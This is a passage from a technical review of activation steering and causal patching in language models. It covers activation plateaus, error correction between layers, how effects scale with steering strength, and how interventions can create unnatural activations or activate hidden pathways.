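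The choice of baseline also changed a conclusion about SAEs. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction had seemed to do far more damage than a uniformly random step of the same length, and researchers had called the reconstruction errors pathological. But uniformly random steps are a weak comparison, because natural activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Compared with the new baselines, the errors looked roughly ordinary, though the match varied by layer. SAE feature directions always had more effect than uniformly random ones, but only some had more effect than the new baseline.

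Lee and Heimersheim's curves include a clear case of the false negative. It involves SAEs trained end to end, which are trained to preserve the model's output as well as the activation. Steps along these SAEs' reconstruction errors changed the output little up to a length of about 50, but the effect rose steeply beyond that.

### Where plateaus form

In 2025, researchers traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the feed-forward blocks. They blended the last token's activation between two prompts, as in the work on stable regions, but froze one kind of block at every layer by fixing its output at the average over all blending steps. Freezing the feed-forward blocks removed the plateaus completely, while freezing the attention blocks barely changed the curve. A version of the model without layer normalisation still had plateaus.

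No single layer produced the plateau and its boundary. The plateau was flatter and the boundary steeper when more layers separated the change from the measurement. Small contractions can compound across layers. If each of 30 layers shrank a deviation by 10%, only about 4% of it would remain. At the boundary, the feed-forward blocks' outputs become unusually sensitive to their inputs, and deviations grow instead. A researcher who intervenes early and measures late should therefore expect more false negatives from small steps than one who measures at the next layer.

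### Pure directions and mixtures

Besides plateaus, the theory of computation in superposition makes the more specific prediction that a network should respond more to a step along one feature than to an equally large step spread over several, because it should suppress noise while letting features through. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) devised a test of this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

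They rotate an activation a toward a direction d, which has length 1 and is at right angles to a:

a(θ) = cos(θ) a + sin(θ) ‖a‖ d

The rotation keeps the activation's norm fixed, so a change in norm can't cause the effect. The default experiment rotates the last token's activation at layer 2 for 30 short prompts and takes the median distance that the activation at the second-to-last layer moves. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest θ at which this distance exceeds a threshold, which is set for each pair of directions at half the largest response that both can reach.

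Next they rotate toward mixtures of the two directions, cos(φ)d₁ + sin(φ)d₂, after making d₁ and d₂ perpendicular. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the plateau-breaking angles of the pure directions, they fit the angles for the mixtures with

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1

This curve is a superellipse. In the rescaled coordinates it is a circle when p = 2, and it bulges toward a square as p grows. An even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a sin θ that is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large to break the plateau as either direction needs alone. That factor is 1 for p = 2, about 1.05 for p = 2.3, 1.12 for p = 3 and 1.41 in the limit of a square.

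With p = 2, the mixtures are as effective as the pure directions once each axis has been rescaled, because a circle has no special axes. In the full space, the response then depends on dᵀAd for some matrix A, which has no more independent axes than the space has dimensions, while superposition requires more features than dimensions. Even with fewer features, p = 2 wouldn't make every feature more effective than the mixtures. If some of A's axes are stronger than others, a mixture of strong features can have more effect than the weakest feature, and if all are equally strong, every direction has the same effect.

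For very small steps, p is 2 for any directions, because the output moves by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives and v is the step, and steps with the same ‖Jv‖ form an ellipse. A gradient can show that the output is more sensitive to one direction than another, but p rises above 2 only with finite steps.

Contrastive directions are differences between mean activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The MELBO method searches, without labels, for directions that have a large effect on later layers.

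| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Differences of randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The randomly paired differences are the strictest control, because they share the natural variation of activations and lack only a common concept. The MELBO result is weaker evidence than the other two, because its interval almost reaches 2 and because a method that searches for unusually sensitive directions might be expected to find some that beat their own mixtures.

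Contrastive directions also had exponents above 2 in five other models: Yi-1.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Aya-Expanse-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The exponents stayed above 2 across changes of layer, threshold and output measure, and with plain addition instead of rotation. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned contrastive directions toward random ones, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

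They checked the method on a toy network whose true features they knew. The two-layer network removes noise from inputs that have 4 to 16 times as many features as the network has neurons. True feature directions gave exponents between 3 and 3.4, and random directions gave 2. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features gave 2.3 to 2.6, so the values in language models could come from imperfect estimates of more strongly privileged directions. They acknowledge that the toy network differs too much from a language model to rely much on its exact numbers.

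The exponents are consistent, but the effect is small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture needs a step only about 5% larger than a pure direction does. A tilted ellipse can produce a curve that is hard to tell from this superellipse. The ellipse tilts this way when the downstream effects of the two directions partly oppose each other, and a cosine of about −0.09 between those effects would be enough. Repeating the sweep with the sign of one direction reversed would distinguish the two explanations. The exponent would fall to about 1.8 if the ellipse is tilted, but stay above 2 if the network is more sensitive to pure directions of either sign.

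A high exponent p doesn't by itself show that a direction is a feature. In preliminary searches for directions with the highest p, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Error correction or ordinary good behaviour

A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's report offered a simpler explanation without superposition. A model that performs well on ordinary text must give similar answers to slightly different inputs, so its output should be stable around natural activations. Training doesn't require the same stability around artificial activations. If the model also stores information along particular directions, a random step barely moves the activation along any of them, while a step along one of them has a larger effect.

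Heimersheim replied that this gives a reason to expect stability but doesn't explain how the network produces it. When he perturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second, the difference between natural and random directions disappeared, so it must develop in the layers between. He agreed that the mechanism doesn't have to involve superposition, since neurons that respond only above a threshold might be enough.

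The exponents narrow the choice somewhat. A purely linear readout along directions would give p = 2, so a higher exponent suggests a nonlinear response to particular directions. But a network without superposition could have thresholds too. The argument that p = 2 is insufficient depends on the network having more privileged directions than dimensions, but the study tested only 33 contrastive directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. The study therefore supports direction-specific thresholds better than it supports superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also allow that plateaus could reflect learned robustness, or a tendency to return activations to a lower-dimensional surface where natural activations lie.

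*In search of natural features* (2026) looks for such thresholds in one feed-forward block of GPT-2 small. It scores a direction by comparing how strongly the block amplifies small changes along it when the activation's component in that direction is large and when it is small. SAE features score higher than ordinary activations, which fits the idea that the block treats features specially, but other directions score higher still. In the simplest setup, searches from over 100,000 tokens all ended at the same four directions, including one associated with the word "the" and another with spaces. These results are preliminary, and the score depends partly on the text used to compute it.

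There is better evidence that later layers actively change unnatural activations. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. Natural activations generally grow from layer to layer, but the artificial ones shrank at many layers. An activation shrinks only if the layer's output points against it, which is unlikely by chance in so many dimensions. After more layers, the artificial ones grew at a nearly natural rate.

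Insensitivity alone doesn't explain this behaviour. It is consistent with both feature-specific correction and a return to a surface of natural activations. A normal growth rate doesn't prove that the activation has become natural in other respects.

### Layers that counteract each other

Small steps can also fade because the next layer cancels them. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2025) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. Over about 100,000 tokens, the contributions of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of around −0.2, so each layer partly undid the one before. Layers further apart mostly added unrelated or reinforcing content. The pattern emerged during pretraining and appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Phi.

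To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution from zero to twice its normal size before the next layer received it. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the scale. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often added some of it back, which would make an ablation look less damaging.

The next layer cancels some changes and reinforces others. For a small change Δ along an eigenvector of that layer's (symmetrised) derivative matrix, with eigenvalue λ, the layer adds roughly λΔ, leaving (1 + λ)Δ. Patrawala and colleagues looked at the fifty eigenvectors along which a layer's contribution was largest, which together accounted for at least 15% of its variance. Many had eigenvalues near −1, where the change is almost completely cancelled, and another group had eigenvalues near 0.5, where it is reinforced.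 They suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context, though they did not test this interpretation.

This cancellation can't be the general explanation of plateaus, since GPT-2 and Phi have plateaus without it. It also doesn't produce a threshold by itself. If the next layer cancelled 80% of every step, the remaining effect would be small but proportional to the step, and the slope would predict it correctly. A threshold appears only if the amount a layer can cancel is limited. For example, if a layer can cancel at most two units, a step of one unit has no effect and a step of five leaves three.

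The correction seems to have a limit, because it began to weaken when the previous layer's contribution exceeded twice its normal size. Patrawala and colleagues propose this as a reason steering with SAE features can require up to ten times a feature's largest natural activation. They did not test whether steering starts to work when the correction fails.

### Stepping across a boundary

If plateaus have boundaries, a good step carries the activation over the boundary without overshooting the region beyond. The distance to the boundary differs between activations, so no fixed strength suits them all. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English toward Chinese. They moved each activation along a circle in the steering direction and computed how quickly the output a few layers later changed. The output changed slowly around the natural activation, faster at a barrier,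 and slowly again in a second region, where the model produced Chinese. They chose the strength that placed the activation where the output changed most slowly in that second region.

On English text from the wider web, this method raised the share of next tokens in Chinese to 77.9%, from 74.8% with a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 other activations. On Wikipedia, the source of the tuning data, it raised the share only from 68.1% to 69.1%. Choosing the best strength for every token by trial would have given 82.4% on the web text and 79.1% on Wikipedia. Some tokens stayed in English at every strength, mostly those that complete a partly written word.

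## How the effect changes with steering strength

Plateaus and their boundaries shape the start of a response curve. Pushing further along the same direction causes more changes, some of which can occur without a plateau because they result from how the model turns scores into probabilities. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, presented at ICML 2026, derives these changes for a simple, exactly solvable model and then looks for them in eleven real language models.

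### A solvable model

In the simplified setting, the vocabulary is split into concepts, which are groups of equal size, for example lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. Every training context contains tokens from only one concept. Each token has one of two probabilities of coming next, a higher one if it belongs to the context's concept and a lower one if it doesn't.

The model stores a vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to give every token a score called a logit. It has no attention or feed-forward blocks. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The analysis assumes that the trained model exactly reproduces the probabilities in the data. The steering vector is the difference between the mean h for contexts inside the target concept and the mean h for contexts outside it.

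Real contexts mix concepts, and abstract concepts rarely have a fixed list of tokens, as the paper acknowledges. What the simplification buys is an exact formula. The steered logits are W(h + αv), so each one changes along a straight line as α grows. A token z with unsteered probability p(z) then has the steered probability

p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over all tokens z′. M(z) is the token's average log-probability in the contexts that express the concept, minus its average in the contexts used for contrast. It is positive for tokens in the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

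Suppose we steer toward joy and only four tokens can come next: "joyful" (M = 2), "glad" (M = 1), "table" (M = 0) and "gloomy" (M = −1). The last column gives the rise in cross-entropy, the usual training loss, assuming the unsteered probabilities are the true ones.

| α | joyful | glad | table | gloomy | joyful or glad | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 0 |
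| 1 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 51.8% | 15.2% | 33.0% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 30.9% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.1% | 68.6% | 1.15 |
| 3 | 63.4% | 28.4% | 7.9% | 0.3% | 91.8% | 2.72 |
| 4 | 84.6% | 13.9% | 1.4% | <0.1% | 98.6% | 4.72 |
| 6 | 97.8% | 2.2% | <0.1% | <0.1% | >99.9% | 9.16 |

### One token

"Glad" belongs to the target concept, yet its probability rises and then falls. The reason is in the rate of change:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · (M(z) − average M)

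The average weights each token's M by its current probability. Steering moves probability toward tokens with a high M, so the average keeps rising. A token's probability rises while its M is above the average and falls once the average exceeds it. The probability of "glad" starts to fall just after α = 2.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves that each token's probability peaks at exactly one steering strength, except for tokens with the highest M, which keep rising, and those with the lowest, which keep falling. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than those inside it. Some peak at a negative strength, so positive steering only lowers their probability. Where each token peaks also depends on the prompt, because the prompt sets the starting probabilities.

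A researcher who tracked only the word "glad" would find that steering raises its probability at a strength of 2 and lowers it at a strength of 6. At about 4.5, the probability is back at 9%, so the direction seems to have no effect.

### A whole concept

The combined probability of the target concept never turns back. Call it F. Its log-odds, log(F/(1 − F)), change at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. Every M inside is positive and none outside is, so this gap is always positive. If r is the starting log-odds and ν(α) is the gap added up from 0 to α, then

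F = ½ · [1 + tanh((r + ν(α))/2)]

This is the S-shaped curve that the paper predicts. The prediction constrains the curve mainly by requiring that ν always rise, and never faster than the difference between the highest and lowest M. The formula alone rules out very little, since any probability between 0 and 1 fits it for some ν. In the example, the log-odds rise by 1.5 to 2.0 for each unit of α, which is roughly a straight line, so F roughly follows a standard S-curve.

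Other concepts can behave differently. One whose tokens all have a lower M than the rest of the vocabulary falls steadily. One that contains neither the highest nor the lowest M shrinks toward zero at large strengths of either sign. (The paper's commentary describes such a concept as returning to its unsteered value, but its own proof gives zero.)

The S-curve also explains how a false negative can occur without an activation plateau. A small step adds little to the probability of a rare behaviour, even if its log-odds respond at once. In the invented threshold curve from the previous section, for example, the log-odds are 10(α − 1), a straight line, so a researcher who measured them after a small step would have correctly predicted the effect of a step of 2. On an activation plateau, the log-odds barely move either, so measuring both probability and log-odds can help to tell the two cases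 apart.

### Overall loss

Cross-entropy is lowest when a model's probabilities match those in the data. The simplified model starts exactly there, so the slope of the loss at α = 0 is zero, and any small step in either direction makes the loss worse. The second derivative at zero is the variance of M under the unsteered probabilities, which gives

rise in loss ≈ ½ · α² · variance of M

with the variance averaged over contexts. In the example, the variance is 0.45. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.002, while the probability of "glad" goes from 9.0% to 10.2%. A gradient of the loss would show no effect at all for this direction, or for any other difference of means, however strongly it controls the output.

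The paper's conclusion that steering necessarily degrades overall performance follows only if the model is at the minimum of its loss. A real model isn't exactly there, especially one trained to follow instructions and then tested on ordinary web text. Its loss may have some slope at zero steering strength, in which case steering slightly one way would lower it.

### Very large strengths

The simplified model leaves out normalisation, which takes over at the largest strengths. When a researcher steers a transformer at one layer, the added vector stays in the residual stream, because later blocks only add to the stream. The vector at the last layer is

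h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is the total that the later blocks add. Each block normalises its input first, so its output stays within fixed limits however large α becomes, and R(α) does too. The step αv has no limit. The final normalisation then rescales the sum to a standard length, leaving little except the direction of v. If h and R(α) together have length 500, a step of length 5,000 brings the sum within 6 degrees of v, and a step of length 50,000 brings it within 0.6 degrees.

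With strong positive steering, the logits therefore approach those that v alone would give, whatever the prompt was. With strong negative steering, they approach those that −v would give. The loss in a transformer therefore levels off, whereas in the simplified model it keeps growing, by about 2.3 per unit of α in the example, because the tokens that steering disfavours become ever less likely. The target concept's probability in a transformer also levels off, at a value that depends on v and isn't necessarily close to 100%.

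### The test on eleven models

The eleven models have between 9 million and 8 billion parameters. Ten come from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families, and the researchers trained the eleventh, a one-layer model, themselves. They steered toward 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. For each concept, another language model wrote 500 texts that expressed it. In the main experiments, the steering vector was the difference of means between these texts and 500 that the steered model wrote from an empty prompt.

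The probabilities of single tokens changed much as the theory predicts. Among the eight most likely tokens at α = 200, most rose and then fell in probability, while a few kept rising. This selection leaves out tokens whose probability peaked early and then fell to near zero, so the plots probably understate how common this fall is. The loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero steering strength and flat at large strengths.

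The theory was less successful at predicting which tokens would dominate at large steering strengths. These tokens had the most extreme values of M when the researchers steered the final layer, but generally not when they steered earlier ones. When they steered early layers, the dominant tokens were often unrelated to the concept.

Concept probability gave the weakest match. The researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and asked a judge model whether each one expressed the concept. Most of the curves were S-shaped, but they were cleaner for joy than for lying, and erratic for early layers and for Llama 2. At some strengths, a dash or a full stop became the most likely token, and the text degenerated and no longer expressed the concept.

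When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the measured probability of evil text rose, dipped and rose again as steering strength increased. The first rise occurred largely because the judge counted texts with words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter prompt for the judge, with examples of what not to count, removed most of that rise.

Counting sampled texts can also hide a real change. The procedure gives 384 completions at each strength. If steering raised a concept's frequency tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1% of completions, the sample would usually contain no example of the concept. The judge-based curve would then stay at zero, although the token probabilities would show the increase.

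### Curves from an agent

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* measured a steered model's actions rather than the probabilities of its words. The model worked through 50 scenarios in which it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user a question. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user.

The paper sorts its five directions into three patterns. For autonomy and deference, the effect follows an inverted U, growing with steering strength until the output collapses. For tool-use eagerness, the effect switches from harm to a new behaviour, as described earlier, which the paper calls a phase transition. Steering along persistence or risk calibration only suppresses behaviour, so the model asks fewer questions but does nothing in their place.

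The table gives averages per scenario for two of the directions, with steering at every token position.

| Direction | Strength | Questions to the user | Other tool calls | Scenarios with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Autonomy | 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| Autonomy | 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| Autonomy | 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
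| Tool use | 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 52% |
| Tool use | 2 | 0.34 | 1.48 | 58% |
| Tool use | 3 | 0.26 | 4.00 | 26% |

For autonomy, the apparent effect of strong steering depends on which of the three measures is used. A strength of 5 looks best if the measure is questions to the user, which fall by 0.89 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 at a strength of 2. But at 5 the model has stopped using tools altogether. The study's measure of autonomy has the same flaw, because it counts a scenario as autonomous whenever the model asks no questions, even if it also uses no tools. At a strength of 2, the persistence and risk-calibration directions, which the paper classes as failures, raised this measure by 1.29 standard deviations, while the autonomy direction raised it by only 0.94.

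Whether a phase transition appears also depends on the measure. The average number of other tool calls rises at every strength, from 0.30 to 4.00. The share of scenarios without any call rises and then falls, which is the pattern the paper describes. The standardised effect on other tool calls rises from 0.32 to 0.63, then falls to 0.39. The average nearly triples during that final fall, but the spread between scenarios grows even faster. An effect of 0.39 implies a standard deviation of roughly 13 calls around the average of 4, so a few scenarios must have produced a large share of the calls.

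The study also tried only three strengths along this direction. The model behaved differently at strengths 2 and 3, but the results don't show whether the change between them was sudden.

The paper's claim that direction matters as well as step size has better support. The autonomy vector has a length of 10.6, so a strength of 5 gives a step of 53, which stopped all tool use. The tool-use vector, applied one layer earlier, has a length of 23.8, so a strength of 3 gives a larger step of 72, but the model still called tools in 74% of scenarios.

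### Sudden switches from smooth curves

A single generated text can change abruptly even when every probability changes smoothly. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B with single SAE features, including one that responds to mentions of tennis. Without steering, the model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. With a coefficient of 1 on the tennis feature, it completed the prompt with soccer and later mentioned basketball, but never tennis. With a coefficient of 2, it generated text about tennis and famous players, and later moved on to other sports.

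Someone who tried only the smaller coefficient might conclude that the researchers had mislabelled the feature. Ronge and colleagues leave the cause open, but the simplified model illustrates one possible cause. In the invented example, the most likely word is "table" at strengths of 0 and 1, "glad" at 2 and "joyful" from 3 upward. A weakly related word is the most likely at intermediate strengths, until the most strongly related one overtakes it. Soccer may have been a weakly related topic of this kind, though one text per coefficient isn't enough to tell. Measuring the probabilities of the candidate words at several coefficients would settle it.

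The coefficient needed also differed between features. It was 2 for a feature about coffee, 10 for one about regret and sadness, and 15 for one about lists. Ronge and colleagues point out that researchers can't find these useful values with a test of general ability. A 2024 Anthropic study of 29 features had found that coefficients between −5 and 5 barely lowered a model's score on a knowledge benchmark, but this could equally mean that the features did very little.

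### Where a straight line fits

Some responses to steering strength look far simpler. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) steered 14 models along directions for five moral concerns that psychologists distinguish: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each direction, they measured the model's average rating, on a five-point scale, of the questionnaire items about the same concern. They computed this average from the probabilities of the five possible answers, which avoids sampling noise.

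The experiment used seven steering strengths, from −20% to +20% of the average activation norm. A straight line explained at least 90% of the variation in the effect (R² ≥ 0.90) for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern. In a case study of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, R² was above 0.97 for care, fairness and sanctity. The slope for care was almost six times the slope for authority.

Yu and colleagues tried every layer and chose the one with the steepest slope among those where R² was at least 0.90. Their result shows that nearly every model had at least one layer with a roughly linear response for each concern. It doesn't show that the response was linear at most layers. They also limited steering to 20% of the norm so that the models would keep their general abilities.

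A high R² on these seven points does not rule out an S-curve. For example, if the log-odds of a probability rise steadily from −3 to +3 over the same range, the probability goes from 5% to 95% and flattens clearly at both ends, yet a straight line fitted to it has an R² of 0.97. The linear result is compatible with the theory because the middle of an S-curve is close to straight. The line summarizes the effect well within the tested range, but it gives no reason to expect the same trend outside that range.

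### Adding and removing

Steps of equal size in opposite directions often change a concept's probability by different amounts. In the joy example, a step of +2 raises the probability from 10% to 69%, but a step of −2 lowers it by less than 10 points, to 0.4%, because it was already low. The asymmetry reverses on a prompt where the probability is already 92%, as in the row for α = 3. One more unit then raises it by 7 points, and one less lowers it by 23.

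When a prompt already makes a behaviour likely, removing a direction changes the probability of the behaviour more than amplifying the direction does. This asymmetry comes from measuring the output as a probability. The effect is nearly symmetrical in log-odds, where steps of +2 and −2 from the original prompt change the concept by +3.0 and −3.4. A comparison of ablation with amplification should therefore state how likely the behaviour was before the intervention.

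SAE features add another asymmetry because their activations are never negative. Ronge and colleagues multiply a feature's existing activation by a coefficient and add the result to that activation, so +1 doubles it and −1 removes it. They successfully used +2 to bring out coffee and −2 to suppress it. The +2 setting tripled the feature's natural activation, but −2 made it negative, which never happens on ordinary text.

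Steering with a negative coefficient can also help show what a feature responds to. Another feature, in layer 29, had the automatically generated label "references to coffee". When Ronge and colleagues steered it with a coefficient of −20 on a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of the "coffin" it wrote without steering. Together with the feature's activations on ordinary text, this suggests the feature responds to the letters "coff" rather than to the drink.

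The side effects of steering can also depend on its sign. Yu and colleagues tested 11 of their models on 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, at up to 40% of the norm. Qwen2.5-7B's base model lost 5.2 percentage points at −40% but only 1.3 at +40%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost 2.9 and 0.7 points at the same strengths. The base version of Mistral 7B lost about the same in both directions, 4.7 and 4.4 points. The theorem about loss predicts equal damage from small steps of either sign, but it doesn't cover steps this large or test accuracy. Checking that a model keeps its abilities when steered in one direction therefore doesn't provide evidence about the other direction.

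## When strong interventions produce unnatural states

A model can keep its general abilities under steering and still produce the target behaviour through a mechanism it never uses on ordinary inputs. A response curve doesn't reveal this because it records only the output. The risk grows with step size, because larger steps are more likely to produce an off-distribution state, an activation unlike those the model produces on ordinary inputs. But a patch can also produce such a state even when each of its values occurs on ordinary inputs.

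### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a circle. Suppose that the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius r. A researcher builds a patched activation from the first coordinate of one natural activation and the second coordinate of another. Measured from the centre, the two activations are (u₁, u₂) and (v₁, v₂), so the patched one is (u₁, v₂). It lies outside the disc if

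u₁² + v₂² > r²

Suppose natural activations lie in a disc of radius r. Patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, 1.41r from the centre, even though each coordinate has a natural value. If activations filled the disc evenly, about 9% of randomly chosen pairs would give a point outside it. Grant and colleagues prove that every convex shape has this problem except a box with its sides parallel to the axes, where the value of one coordinate doesn't limit the others.

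They then tested whether three common methods produce activations that diverge from natural ones. The first two, which they tested in Llama 3 8B Instruct, were adding a difference of means to activations and replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions. The third was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the activation space so that patching some of the rotated coordinates makes the model give the answer that a hypothesised algorithm predicts.

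To measure divergence, they used the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that one set of points must move to match another. All three methods produced activations that were further from a set of natural activations than a second natural set was. Grant and colleagues stress that this divergence doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong. Whether it matters depends on how it affects the network's computation.

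### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some divergence has no effect on later computation. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a vector v with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. Similarly, if later nonlinear layers use only the sign of a coordinate, a patch can change its value from 5 to 1 without changing the output, even if 1 never occurs naturally alongside the rest of that activation. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless to claims about the overall computation. It could still mislead someone who wanted to know what a single weight contributes, because individual products inside Wh change.

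Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs of the relevant kind. Grant and colleagues build a small example with activations (a, b, c, d) and three units. Each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network chooses class A if the three outputs add up to more than zero. The natural class-A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural class-B activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Unit 3 is inactive for all four. The difference of means from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The table shows the effect of adding different multiples of this difference to the class-B activations. Grant and colleagues use a multiple of 1, and the other rows extend their example.

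| Starting activation | Multiple | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

At a multiple of 1, the network changes its answer to class A in both cases. In the first case, the change comes only through hidden unit 3. In the second, it comes through unit 1, which also responds to a natural class-A activation. Doubling the step in the second case makes the total eight times as large, but half of that total comes from the hidden unit, and the response curve would show only a stronger effect.

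Grant and colleagues suggest checking the patched activation by projecting it back onto the region between natural class-A activations. In the first case, unit 3 then becomes inactive and the network no longer outputs "class A". But both patched activations project to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which is halfway between two natural activations and isn't necessarily natural itself. The total there is zero, so the second case also fails the check, even though it never used the hidden unit.

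A hidden pathway can also have a delayed effect. An extended version of the example adds a number that represents context, and the network can also answer "class C". On natural activations, it gives that answer only when the context number exceeds 1.25. After the patch, 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested the patch only in contexts below 0.75 would see the intended answer and miss the change. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, and point out that testing every context is infeasible.

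### Training patches to stay closer to natural activations

Grant and colleagues propose reducing divergence while learning what to patch. If a patch is meant to give one variable the value x and leave another at y, they average natural activations in which the variables already have those values. A counterfactual latent loss then penalises the patched activation for its distance from this average:

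loss = ½‖patched − average‖² − ½ cos(patched, average)

They added this loss to DAS in a language model with 7 billion parameters. When the loss was given a small weight, it reduced the earth mover's distance without reducing the share of patches that produced the intended answer.

In a synthetic task with ten classes, they used only a version of the loss restricted to the coordinates that mattered. Divergence along those coordinates fell from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with both. The new loss also did better when they learned the patch on one group of classes and tested it on another. Over 30 training runs, greater divergence in training was correlated with lower accuracy on the unfamiliar classes (R² = 0.73).

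These results show that some divergence is avoidable, but not that the remaining patches use natural pathways. The loss penalises both harmless and pernicious divergence, and even a small divergence may be enough to activate a hidden unit.

### A threshold in attention

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) study unnatural routes by comparing two patches at the same place. One patch replaces the whole activation, and the other replaces only its component along a direction learned with DAS. The second patch often has more effect, even though it replaces only part of what the first one does.

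Suppose that switching prompts changes an activation by Δ = (1, 0), and that the output's gradient is (1, 1). Patching the whole activation changes the output by 1. Patching only the component along the direction halfway between these two vectors changes the output by 1.207, because this patch moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although switching prompts doesn't change that coordinate. The rest of the whole-activation patch moves the coordinate back and changes the output by −0.207. The single-direction patch is shorter than the natural change (0.92 instead of 1), so limiting patches to the length of the natural change would not have prevented the unnatural state.

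Attention can turn such a movement into a large effect. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If a token has weight w and its score rises by s while the other scores stay fixed, the new weight is

w′ = w·exp(s) / (1 − w + w·exp(s))

The weight reaches about one half when s = log(1/w). For a token that starts with a weight of 0.1%, this is 6.9.

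| Rise in score | New weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 5.2% |
| 6.9 | 50% |
| 9 | 89% |

A natural patch may not move the score at all. Let a be the gradient of the score with respect to the activation. To first order, patching the whole activation raises the score by a·Δ, which is zero if the two vectors are at right angles. A patch along a direction d of length 1 raises it by (a·d)(d·Δ), which can be as large as

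½(a·Δ + ‖a‖‖Δ‖)

With a·Δ = 0, ‖a‖ = 2 and ‖Δ‖ = 10, patching along the best direction raises the score by 10 and the weight from 0.1% to 96%, though the patch is only 7.1 long. Steering should be able to cross the same threshold, since adding αd raises the score by α(a·d) to first order and the researcher can keep increasing α. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested patches, not steering, so the claim about steering is an inference.

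### How often learned patches exceed natural ones

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured effects as multiples of T, the change in the output when the whole prompt changes. They first patched the final activation, just before the output, where replacing the whole activation gives exactly T. Across fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, standard DAS produced an effect larger than T in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could do so. The median effect was between 1.64T and 3.00T, depending on the model. When they trained the same kind of patch to match T instead, the median deviation from T was 3%.

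In six smaller models, DAS had significantly more effect than the whole-state patch at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. A site is one part of the sentence at one layer. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when combined with patching another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04T, but one in ten exceeded 0.43T.

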